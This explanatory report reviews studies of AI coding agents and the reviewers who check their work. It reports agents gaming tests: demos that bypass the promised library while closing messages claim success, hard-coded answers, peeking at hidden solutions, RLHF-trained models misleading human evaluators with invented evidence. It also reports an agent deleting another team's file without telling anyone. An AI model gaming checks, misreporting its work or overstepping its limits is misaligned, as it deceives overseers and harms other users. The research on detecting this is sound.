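Ma and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a visible check by running agents with and without access to the scoring tests. The agents were asked to rebuild an existing web component in a different programming framework. The component was a data table that users can sort, select from and resize, and the new version had to be a reusable library, a package of code that other developers can build into their own applications. The team scored the result with 222 automated tests that operate the table in a browser, as a user would.

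Such tests need a page to run on, so they test a demo application that is supposed to use the library, but they don't check whether it does. The team ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In one, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them and see which passed, but the instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the team removed that warning and some other guidance. The agents never saw the test code.

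The team then checked whether the demo used the library for each of four functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table gives scores out of 222 and the number of runs in which the demo bypassed the library for at least one function.

| Model | No access to tests | Access, with warning | Access, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189; no bypass | 222 in all three; no bypass | 222 in all three; bypass in two |
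| GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173; no bypass | 221 and 222 with bypass; 161 without | 221 to 222; bypass in all three |

In seven of the 12 runs with access, the demo did some or most of the work itself. In 12 instances, the library contained working code for a function that the demo never used. In another eight, it had no working code for the function. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

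To confirm that the code was unused, the team replaced it with code that does nothing and reran the tests. When they replaced the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests for a Claude library whose demo did use its resizing code. Overall, replacing any of the 12 unused pieces of library code broke no tests, while replacing any of the three in-use pieces the team tested did.

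Claude bypassed the library only when the warning was absent, and in four of its six runs with access to the tests it got full marks through a working library. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in every run in which it used the tests, with or without the warning. In the one run where it had access to the tests but never ran them, it delivered a real library that scored 161, about the same as the runs without access. Access to the tests therefore led to a bypass only when the agent started working toward them.

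When Claude had access to the tests, it did not write its own tests or package its library for publication in any run, even the runs that used the library throughout. Without access, it wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run and packaged the library for publication.

An ordinary reviewer would have trouble noticing any of this. The demo works when someone clicks through it, the tests pass, and the agent's closing message describes the library the reviewer asked for. In the run that delivered a single file, the agent listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and reported that all 222 tests passed. Lang and colleagues left that sort of message out of their model, and here it was misleading. The flaw would show up when another developer tried to use the library in a different application, perhaps several increments later.

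The study covers only one task and two configurations of one product, so it can't establish how common the behavior is, as Ma and colleagues also point out. They don't call it cheating, since the tests were sound and a proper library could pass all of them, but the work still counts as a gamed deliverable.

### How often agents cheat

The most current cheating rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company opened in December 2026. One of its benchmarks tests agents in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate,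 at 62.8%.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A reviewer who checked only the free space would have been satisfied.

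Differences this large change what a reviewer should worry about. The next table replaces the 10% rate of gamed attempts in the earlier example with four of these rates. It keeps the same acceptance rates and the same ratio of two good attempts for every honestly flawed one.

| Gamed share of attempts | Gamed share of accepted work | Gamed share of accepted defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.9% | 9% |
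| 8.0% | 8.8% | 51% |
| 18.6% | 20% | 73% |
| 62.8% | 65% | 95% |

With the best model, honest mistakes would make up about nine-tenths of the defects that pass review. With the worst, a reviewer would accept more gamed work than good work. These figures are only illustrative, because Gray Swan's rates come from its own test scenarios and there is no reason to expect an agent to cheat equally often on a password page. The rates also don't measure how much of the cheating a reviewer would have noticed.

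Other tests give very different numbers. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A Chinese news report on the research, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Those models are older than the best ones on Gray Swan's list and did different tasks, so the two sets of figures don't show whether cheating has declined.

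The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran the same four models on two existing benchmarks. The models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, but at most 2% on EvilGenie. In the team's own benchmark, the reference solution and the tests sit in a folder that the agent can open but shouldn't. When the instructions included no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened files there in about 35% of tasks and GLM-5.2 in 45%. GLM-5.2 had the highest gaming rate of the four models on this benchmark and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

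A single cheating rate doesn't describe a model very well, because the rate depends on what the agent can access and how hard the task is. Roth and colleagues found more gaming on tasks that took the models longer to solve.

### Gaming, inability and intent

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking. But an agent that tried and failed to make the database's features work together would produce the same gap.

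Some of their evidence suggests that the models were unable to do better. Weaker models had larger gaps, and on several tasks the gap hardly changed when the visible tests included combinations of features. But inability doesn't explain the lookup table. A failed attempt to write a compiler wouldn't produce a table of stored answers, and the same run had already produced a real compiler.

The comparison by Ma and colleagues is cleaner, though not perfect. Both models built a real library whenever they worked without the tests, so they were able to build one. But GPT-5.5 never came close to full marks with a library that its demo used for all four functions. Its four runs of that kind scored between 148 and 173. It may have bypassed the library partly because it couldn't make the library good enough, in which case inability contributed to the gaming. The higher rates of gaming on harder tasks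 fit this explanation.

The agents' own words don't settle whether they lacked integrity or competence. One GPT-5.5 run announced that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds like a decision to build for the tests. But a Claude run also used the tests to find the minimum it needed to implement, and its library worked. Ma and colleagues see such remarks as evidence of a lack of integrity. They also see evidence of a lack of competence in the closing messages, because an agent that describes a library it didn't build may not realize the library is missing.

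The argument about review holds whichever explanation is right, because the calculation at the start uses only how common each type of work is and how often the reviewer accepts it. Honest mistakes go through the same filter, and the ones that survive are mostly those outside the reviewer's view. Suppose that of the 300 honestly flawed attempts, 250 have flaws where the reviewer looks and 50 have flaws somewhere else. If the reviewer accepts 8% of the first group and 80% of the second, 20 and 40 get through, which gives the same total of 60 as before. Review has then raised the share of honest mistakes that are outside the reviewer's view from a sixth to two-thirds. These 40 and the 80 gamed items make up 120 of the 140 defects in the accepted work.

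Gamed work can also pass review without the agent deceiving anyone. In one run by Roth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 read the hidden tests, matched its program to the reference solution it found there, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without that file. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would have missed both the admission and the offer. According to 茄子, AISI also cautions that cheating doesn't show that a model has a humanlike intent to deceive.

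The distinction does matter when the reviewer changes the check. A reviewer who starts trying combined queries will find the database's flaw almost at once, because the flaw was there for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. The fake compiler would also fail on any new C program, but if the agent could run that program before delivering, it could add its answer to the table.

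## What human and AI reviewers catch

The hypothetical reviewer in the family-history example accepted 20% of honest mistakes and 80% of gamed work. Real reviewers may do better or worse, and on many projects they don't look at every increment.

### People checking programs against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can make wrong programs harder for people to spot. They first observed human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this in training, they rewarded a small model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

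Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one.

The reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% for the earlier model's programs to 45.7% for the trained model's. On problems that both versions got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the earlier model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. Their overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems. They put no less effort into reviewing the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

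Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the evaluator rejected the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's own tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on running tests, which the model had learned to pass.

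This is specification gaming, though nobody asked the model to mislead anyone. The narrow reward seems to be the cause, because a model trained against the full set of tests solved more problems, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

A second experiment is closer to reading an agent's closing summary. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, together with its argument for that answer. After the model was trained, their approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the evidence was more convincing and the model contradicted itself less.

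The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now very old. The programming result (*p* = 0.049) comes from only ten evaluators. The model also trained on a close imitation of its reviewers' habits, which a commercial agent may never do. Still, the experiment shows that people can catch less with the same effort.

### How often anyone looks

Wen and colleagues paid people to look at every program. In shared projects, developers usually propose changes as pull requests, which others can inspect and discuss before the changes are merged into the main code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

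In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Much of the low rate of human participation therefore probably reflects the kind of project where agents do most of the work, rather than neglect of AI-written code in particular.

People's behavior in those projects differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, people handled 25% of the human-written ones without an AI reviewer, but only 8% of the agents'. About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Such an instruction may follow a careful reading of the code or just pass along an error message.

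The record also misses some review, because a change that a maintainer reads closely and merges without comment counts as unreviewed in these figures. However, a comment saying only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review.

Lower trust in AI-written code doesn't clearly lead to more careful review. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, but they reported much the same range of checks for both. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect more care or more mistakes to fix.

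### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI, within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer did double, and review changed a great deal:

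| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

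Some of the evidence is more reassuring and suggests that some reviewers were still paying attention. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-written ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, with no more rounds of revision.

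The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work.

### What a flat revert rate can mean

Perhaps the agents' code was good, and the AI reviewers caught the problems that people no longer had time to find. Many of the missing human comments may also have been about style, and losing them may have done no harm. If so, review kept up with the work even though fewer people were doing it.

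Developers revert only the defects they know about. The revert rate is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of merged changes that are defective, the share of those defects that someone finds, and the share of found defects that developers revert rather than patch. Suppose 10% of merged changes are defective, developers find half of the defects, and they revert a fifth of those they find. The revert rate is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%. If the defect rate doubles to 20% and developers find only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 1%, but undetected defects rise from 5% of merged changes to 15%.

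Agents may also change the last of these numbers, because developers have less reason to undo a whole change when an agent can write a fix in minutes. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. This might mean that the new code had more bugs, or that developers finally had time to fix old ones. The team couldn't tell which without data from the company's issue tracker. They treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage.

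A flat revert rate is especially weak evidence about gamed work, because a flaw like the unused library that Ma and colleagues found could easily take more than two weeks to notice.

### Half the time for each increment

A simple model shows why reviewers' workload matters. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't yet noticed a defect has the same chance of noticing it in each minute of looking. The chance of catching it within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *k* is larger for defects that are easier to see.

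A reviewer who catches 90% of defects has a *kt* of about 2.3. If twice as many increments arrive and the reviewer works the same hours, *t* halves, *kt* falls to about 1.15, and the catch rate falls to 68%. The reviewer then misses 32% of defects instead of 10%, and with twice as many increments, the number of missed defects rises about 6.3-fold.

The table does the same calculation for three reviewers, assuming 100 defects before the increase and 200 after it.

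| Caught before | Caught in half the time | Missed before | Missed after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 50 | 141 | 2.8-fold |
| 90% | 68% | 10 | 63 | 6.3-fold |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 20 | 20-fold |

Shortening review time raises the miss rate most for careful reviewers, because they need enough time to keep it very low. Reviewers who were already skimming miss a lot even with more time.

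None of this is a forecast for the company that He and colleagues studied. They didn't measure how long people spent on each review, and AI reviewers took over some of the work. The model also doesn't account for the fact that a sensible reviewer would spend less time on a changed button color than on a changed permission check.

The model also helps interpret the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Before the training, their evaluators spent about 9 minutes per program and missed 29.6% of the wrong ones, which gives a *k* of about 0.14 per minute. Afterwards they spent about 9.3 minutes and missed 47.9%, so *k* was about 0.08. To match the earlier miss rate, they would have needed roughly 15 minutes per program, but the limit was ten.

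Even that is optimistic for some gamed work. If a flaw lies entirely outside what the reviewer looks at, *k* is zero and extra time doesn't help. For example, a reviewer could click through a demo for hours without learning that it bypasses the library.

### AI reviewers and honest mistakes

The company responded to a shortage of human reviewers by using AI ones. He et al. recorded how often these tools reviewed code, but not how many defects they caught.

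Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, mainly studied long chains of requests in which each builds on the last, but they also tested whether AI models can review finished work. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request, from another attempt by the same model. All ten models then reviewed every implementation without being told which model had written it, for a total of 21,800 reviews. Reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

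The results were bad. The table shows five of the ten reviewers, and the last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
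| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

Seven of the ten were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict. They rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations and still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong ones.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 increments are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten at telling the pairs apart, would accept about 83 correct increments and 8 wrong ones, which would reduce the share of wrong work from 10% to 8.5%. GPT-6 Astra would accept about 37 correct increments and 4 wrong ones. It would reject more than half of the correct ones, and 9.7% of the work it accepted would still be wrong.

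The strict reviewers were also much more lenient with their own code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. They rejected less of their own correct code too, so the difference came from leniency rather than a better understanding of the code. A team that has one of these models check its own output therefore loses much of the model's strictness.

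Running tests rarely helped the reviewers. They wrote working tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, but those tests passed the correct version and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. A likely reason is that a reviewer who misreads the request writes tests that repeat the misreading.

The experiment is hard, which partly explains the scores. An agent had submitted every wrong implementation as finished, often after testing it, so the agents had probably already fixed the easy mistakes. The agents couldn't see the scoring tests and didn't know how anyone would judge them, so the remaining flaws are best understood as honest mistakes. A second reviewer still needs to catch them, because the first agent missed them.

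### AI judges and blatant gaming

AI models did far better in an experiment on detecting cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder where the agent could open and edit the tests. The agent could easily cheat by storing the expected answers or changing the script that checked its answers. AI judges then read the problem and the agent's final program and decided whether the program was a legitimate attempt.

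On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught every known case and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which contained an adjustable setting. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. Gabor and colleagues concluded that the AI judges worked better than held-out tests. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs from Claude Code passed every test with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem.

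This success rests on only four exploits, which were cases where Codex or Claude Code hard-coded test answers among their 290 solutions to the clear problems. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. Gabor and colleagues also assumed that unflagged programs were clean after spot-checking some of them. Zhao and colleagues cite a larger test, TRACE, with 517 recorded runs and 54 kinds of hack, in which GPT-5.2's detection rate was only 63%.

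Still, blatant gaming is plausibly easier for a judge to catch than an honest mistake. A judge who knows nothing about calendars can reject the leap-year function with the two-item list, but not the one that uses "divisible by four". The judges in *EvilGenie* mostly had to recognize a method that couldn't work in general. The reviewers in BOBA had to work out what the correct behavior was, and plausible wrong code contains nothing that shows where the error is.

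The two experiments also used different tasks, short self-contained puzzles in one and changes to real projects in the other, so the type of flaw can't account for the whole difference in results.

Some gaming also leaves no obvious signs. The programs that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators contained no stored answers. A judge could have caught the demos that bypassed the library only by tracing which code they called. Asking an AI judge to look for stored answers and edited tests takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but a program that passes this check may still not work.

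Ambiguous specifications make the judge's job even harder, because a request that doesn't settle what counts as correct may not settle what counts as cheating. Nine of the *EvilGenie* problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers in four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. The judges also disagreed with the human reviewers more often on the ambiguous problems, and Gabor and colleagues admit that most of GPT-5's "errors" were defensible.

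### A compiler that accepts broken programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that a team of AI agents had built outside their experiment. It passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Fully autonomous runs on the same task, including the one that produced the lookup table, had a median gap of 55 points. Zhao and colleagues describe the compiler as the product of continuous human supervision. If that is accurate, the smaller gap suggests that human involvement helps.

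Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the project's 16 agents worked "without active human intervention". He set the task but did not accept or reject each increment, so that kind of review can't explain the smaller gap.

The comparison isn't controlled in other respects either. Carlini's agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 worth of computing, while the autonomous runs typically took a few hours. His agents also developed the compiler against the GCC torture suite, which contains more than 900 test programs. The autonomous runs had 46 visible tests.

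The held-out tests were also partly familiar, because 150 of the 299 came from that same suite. The compiler passes the full suite, so it presumably passed all 150. It would then have passed about 99 of the other 149 tests, or 66%, which makes the gap about 31 points on tests that were new to it. That is still much better than a table of stored answers would do.

In nearly all of the failures, the compiler accepted a program that it should have refused. It compiled a call that passed three numbers to a function that takes two, a variable declared twice in the same place, and a command to leave a loop where there was no loop. It correctly handled more than 97% of valid programs that combined several features.

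The torture suite checks that correct programs run correctly, but not that a compiler rejects incorrect ones, so the agents could pass every test without handling incorrect programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though it looks more like a requirement that nobody tested than an attempt to cheat. Closer supervision might not have helped, because people usually try a compiler on programs they expect to work, and a supervisor who relied on the torture suite would have seen every test pass.

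## How missed defects spread through later increments

The C compiler's missing error checks cause no harm until someone gives it a broken program. Many hidden defects in accepted work are like this. Others do damage sooner, because an agent builds the next increment on top of them.

Accepting flawed work can harm the family-history program in three ways. First, defects can accumulate without affecting each other, as when the leap-year function is wrong for 1900 and the surname search fails on apostrophes. Second, a defect can make later work fail. If the agent builds a page of upcoming birthdays on the faulty leap-year function, the page will be wrong even if its own code is correct. Third, the program's structure can decay. If six working functions each contain their own copy of the date rules, any change to those rules takes six edits, and the agent may miss one.

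Three benchmarks from 2026 measure these effects. None of them includes human review between increments, and most of the failures they record are honest mistakes.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta built their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They looked for changes developers had made to the code and its tests together, and kept a change as a request only if the new tests failed before it and passed after it. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each. A language model wrote each specification from the developers' tests, and models from three families had to agree that it covered everything the tests required.

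The agent starts a fresh conversation for each request and works on the project as the previous request left it. When it submits its work, a grader runs hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones. The agent never learns the results or that it is working through a chain of requests. A silent miss occurs when the agent submits work that fails the current request's tests. The next request arrives anyway. Ten agents each attempted every chain eight times.

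These specifications average about 600 words and name the functions the agent has to provide, so they leave it far less to guess than a two-line prompt would.

The benchmark produces three success rates that are easy to confuse:

| Success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 95% | Requests completed one at a time, on a project whose earlier work all passes its tests |
| 66% to 84%, depending on the agent | Requests completed within the agent's own chains |
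| 51% | Whole chains completed, averaged over the ten agents |

The rate within chains is low mainly because a request is complete only if no test from an earlier request is still failing. In the agents' first attempts, 8.6% of requests had a new failure. Another 18.3% had no new failure but still had an old one.

A chain counts as complete if the final project passes every hidden test, so the 51% includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and later fixed it. Only 39% of attempts got through all 20 requests without a silent miss or a regression (a change that breaks behavior that worked before).

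Mistakes that never affected each other would cause a fall similar to the one from 95% to 51%, so the fall alone doesn't show that mistakes lead to more mistakes. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets 20 in a row right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the agents' actual 39%. Cuadron and Gupta did the same calculation with each model's own rate of first failures, and the result was within three points of the model's actual score for all ten models. Simple accumulation therefore explains how many chains have no failures. Testing whether defects also spread requires looking at what happens after the first failure.

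### What a miss does to the next request

When agents' code is correct, it seems to be almost as easy to build on as the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one with the developers' code and one with the agent's own, after all the earlier requests had passed in both. Success on the agent's code was only about 1 percentage point lower on average, and 3.6 points lower in the worst case. The comparison covers only cases where the agent had passed every earlier request, which may favor easier projects.

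Agents do much worse when the earlier work they build on is wrong. In tests with five models, researchers let the agent continue after a defect went undetected and checked only the next request's own tests, so the old failure didn't count. The next request's failure rate was on average 18 percentage points higher than after verified work.

Part of that increase could be because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests. To check this, the team gave the agent the same next requests for three of the models, but had it start from the developers' correct code. The table shows how often the next request failed.

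| Model | After verified work | After a miss | Same requests as after a miss, on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, and they differ by 9 to 19 points. For Fable 5, about half of the 18-point gap came from harder requests, and the remaining 9 points are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. For Kimi K3, the requests after a miss were no harder than usual, so the broken project seems to explain the whole gap. Starting a fresh conversation on the broken project made little difference, which suggests that the cause is the code more than the agent's memory of writing it.

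One result doesn't fit this explanation well. When the next request didn't touch the missed request's code, the gap was still 14 to 26 points, though with wide margins of error. This may be because new code can depend on a function without changing it. An agent that misreads one specification in a project may also tend to misread the next.

Failures became much more common as defects accumulated. The five models failed 8% to 12% of requests with no open defects, 28% to 39% with two, and 55% to 80% with four. But chains that reached four defects were mostly going badly already, so these figures don't show how much harm each extra defect does.

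Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again later, usually within one or two requests.

### Breaking what already worked

Among the first failures in each chain, 44% involved a regression. In 38.5% of first failures, all the new request's tests passed and only older behavior broke, so a reviewer who tried only the new feature would have seen nothing wrong. The broken behavior was also easy to forget, because the most recent request it belonged to typically came three requests earlier.

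Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in cleo, a project that helps programmers build command-line tools. The eighth request added three labels that a programmer can write above a function to turn it into a command. Each label was supposed to work alone. The ninth request asked for the labels to work together on the same function. GPT-5.6, in a new conversation, looked through the project's history for older behavior that it should preserve. It saw that the labels were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own work on the eighth request, and concluded that nobody relied on them yet. It redesigned the labels so that two of them no longer worked alone, ran the project's visible tests, which passed, and reported that the work was complete. The defect remained until the end of the chain of requests.

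The agent checked for earlier commitments, but it had no record of what the person had asked for in the previous request. The project's own tests didn't include that requirement either, because the benchmark keeps its tests hidden. A team that saves each accepted requirement as a test would probably have fewer of these regressions.

Some recorded failures may not be the agents' fault. A second model reran about a third of the 4,787 failures and attributed 795 of them, or 17% of the total, to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. No one has yet reviewed the specifications by hand. These problems affect the absolute failure rates more than the comparisons, because both sides of each comparison use the same kind of tests.

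### Features that grow in stages

Consecutive requests in a project's history may have little to do with each other. In BOBA-Bench, only about 29% of requests used a function, class or module that the previous request had introduced. The benchmark in *FEATUREARC*, by Wang and colleagues, covers features whose stages depend more closely on each other. It follows 73 features, each developed over 2 to 10 stages, in projects written in four programming languages. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second adds one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third lets jobs accept files. If the first command returns the wrong identifier, the second may wait for a job that doesn't exist.

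Ten agents worked through every feature, each in a single conversation and with no feedback on whether a stage had passed. On average, they passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of finished features passed the tests for the whole feature. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

Agents met the next stage's requirements 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Wang and colleagues read the agents' records and traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage. Of the 525 runs in which any stage failed, only 14 ended with a working feature.

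In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. In the 50 stages where it did notice, it fixed the error 34 times.

Agents in BOBA-Bench tested their work before 97% of submissions, but 59% of their misses came after a test run that passed. When an agent's last test run failed, it said in 321 of 367 cases that the failure was unrelated or had been there before. It checked this by running the same test on the code it had started from in only 23 of those 321 cases.

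Regressions were much less common in FeatureArc. Among runs in which every stage met its requirements when it was built, only 7.3% ended with a finished feature that failed them. The features are much shorter than 20-request chains, and the agent still has the earlier requests in its conversation, which may help it avoid breaking them. But checking only the last stage would have missed many failures. Of the 273 runs in which that stage passed, a quarter failed the tests for the whole feature.

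### What the rates imply over many stages

A simple model shows what FeatureArc's rates would mean over a long project. Suppose each stage either passes or fails, and its chance of passing depends only on the stage before: 70.2% after a pass and 22.6% after a failure. If *x* is the share of stages that pass in the long run, then

*x* = 0.702*x* + 0.226(1 − *x*)

This gives *x* = 0.226/0.524, or about 43%.

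Suppose someone repairs half of the failures before the next stage starts, and a repaired stage is as good a base as one that passed the first time. The second assumption fits what Cuadron and Gupta saw when agents fixed a miss after a failure message. The chance of passing after a failure then becomes 46.4%, the average of 70.2% (the rate after a pass) and 22.6% (the rate after an unrepaired failure). The long-run share of stages that pass rises to about 61%, or to 70% if every failure is repaired.

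| Failures repaired before the next stage | Stages that pass when delivered |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| A quarter | 54% |
| Half | 61% |
| Three-quarters | 66% |
| All | 70% |

The first quarter of repairs adds more than 10 points, and the last quarter adds 4. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on quick review, because a reviewer who catches half of the failures gets about two-thirds of the benefit. But this assumes the failures the reviewer misses do no more harm than the ones they catch.

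The model probably exaggerates how much repair helps, because a failed stage is also a sign that the feature is hard. Suppose defects never spread, and agents pass 90% of stages on the easy half of features and 30% on the hard half. Most passes would come from easy features and most failures from hard ones, so the next stage would pass 75% of the time after a pass and 37.5% after a failure. Repairing a failed stage would not help the next one, because no stage affects another.

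To check whether the difficulty of the feature explained the gap, Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. The pass rate was 72.6% after a pass on the previous stage and 29.0% after a failure, so difficulty explains only a little of the gap. But this comparison is between different agents, and those that failed the previous stage were probably weaker on average and would have done worse on the next one anyway. An agent may also have misunderstood the whole feature from the start, in which case repairing one stage would leave the misunderstanding in place. With the pass rates from this comparison, the model gives 51% without repair and 73% with full repair, so repair adds 21 points instead of 27.

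BOBA-Bench suggests a much smaller effect. Averaged over the three AI models in the earlier table, the next request failed about 11% of the time on correct code and 25% after a miss. Putting those rates into the same model gives 87% without repair and 89% with it. The smaller effect makes sense if defects do most harm when the next increment uses the faulty part directly, as a new stage of the same feature usually does. If so, checking a payment function matters more before asking for refunds than before asking for a new logo.

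Leaving the misses alone may still be harmful despite the gain of 2 points, because the calculation counts only whether each new request works. The old defects remain, and at a failure rate of 11%, a project would pick up about two of them in 20 requests.

The model also overestimates success on long features. For a two-stage feature, multiplying the pass rates gives 0.627 × 0.70, or 44%, which matches the agents' actual completion rate. For five stages the same method gives 15%, but agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more stages. Longer features are either harder at each stage or harder to get right as a whole.

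### Code that works but gets harder to change

Some choices cause trouble later even though they aren't defects. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches source code. The first request covers only Python files, and later requests add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout the program can pass every test for the first request, and a reviewer who knew only that request would have no reason to object. But the agent has to rewrite much of its code when the next languages are added.

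The benchmark has 36 problems like this, with 196 steps in total. Agents start with an empty folder and extend their own program at each step. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to decide how to organize it. Besides testing the programs, the team measured two kinds of decay.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate routes through a function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function gets a weight:

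weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

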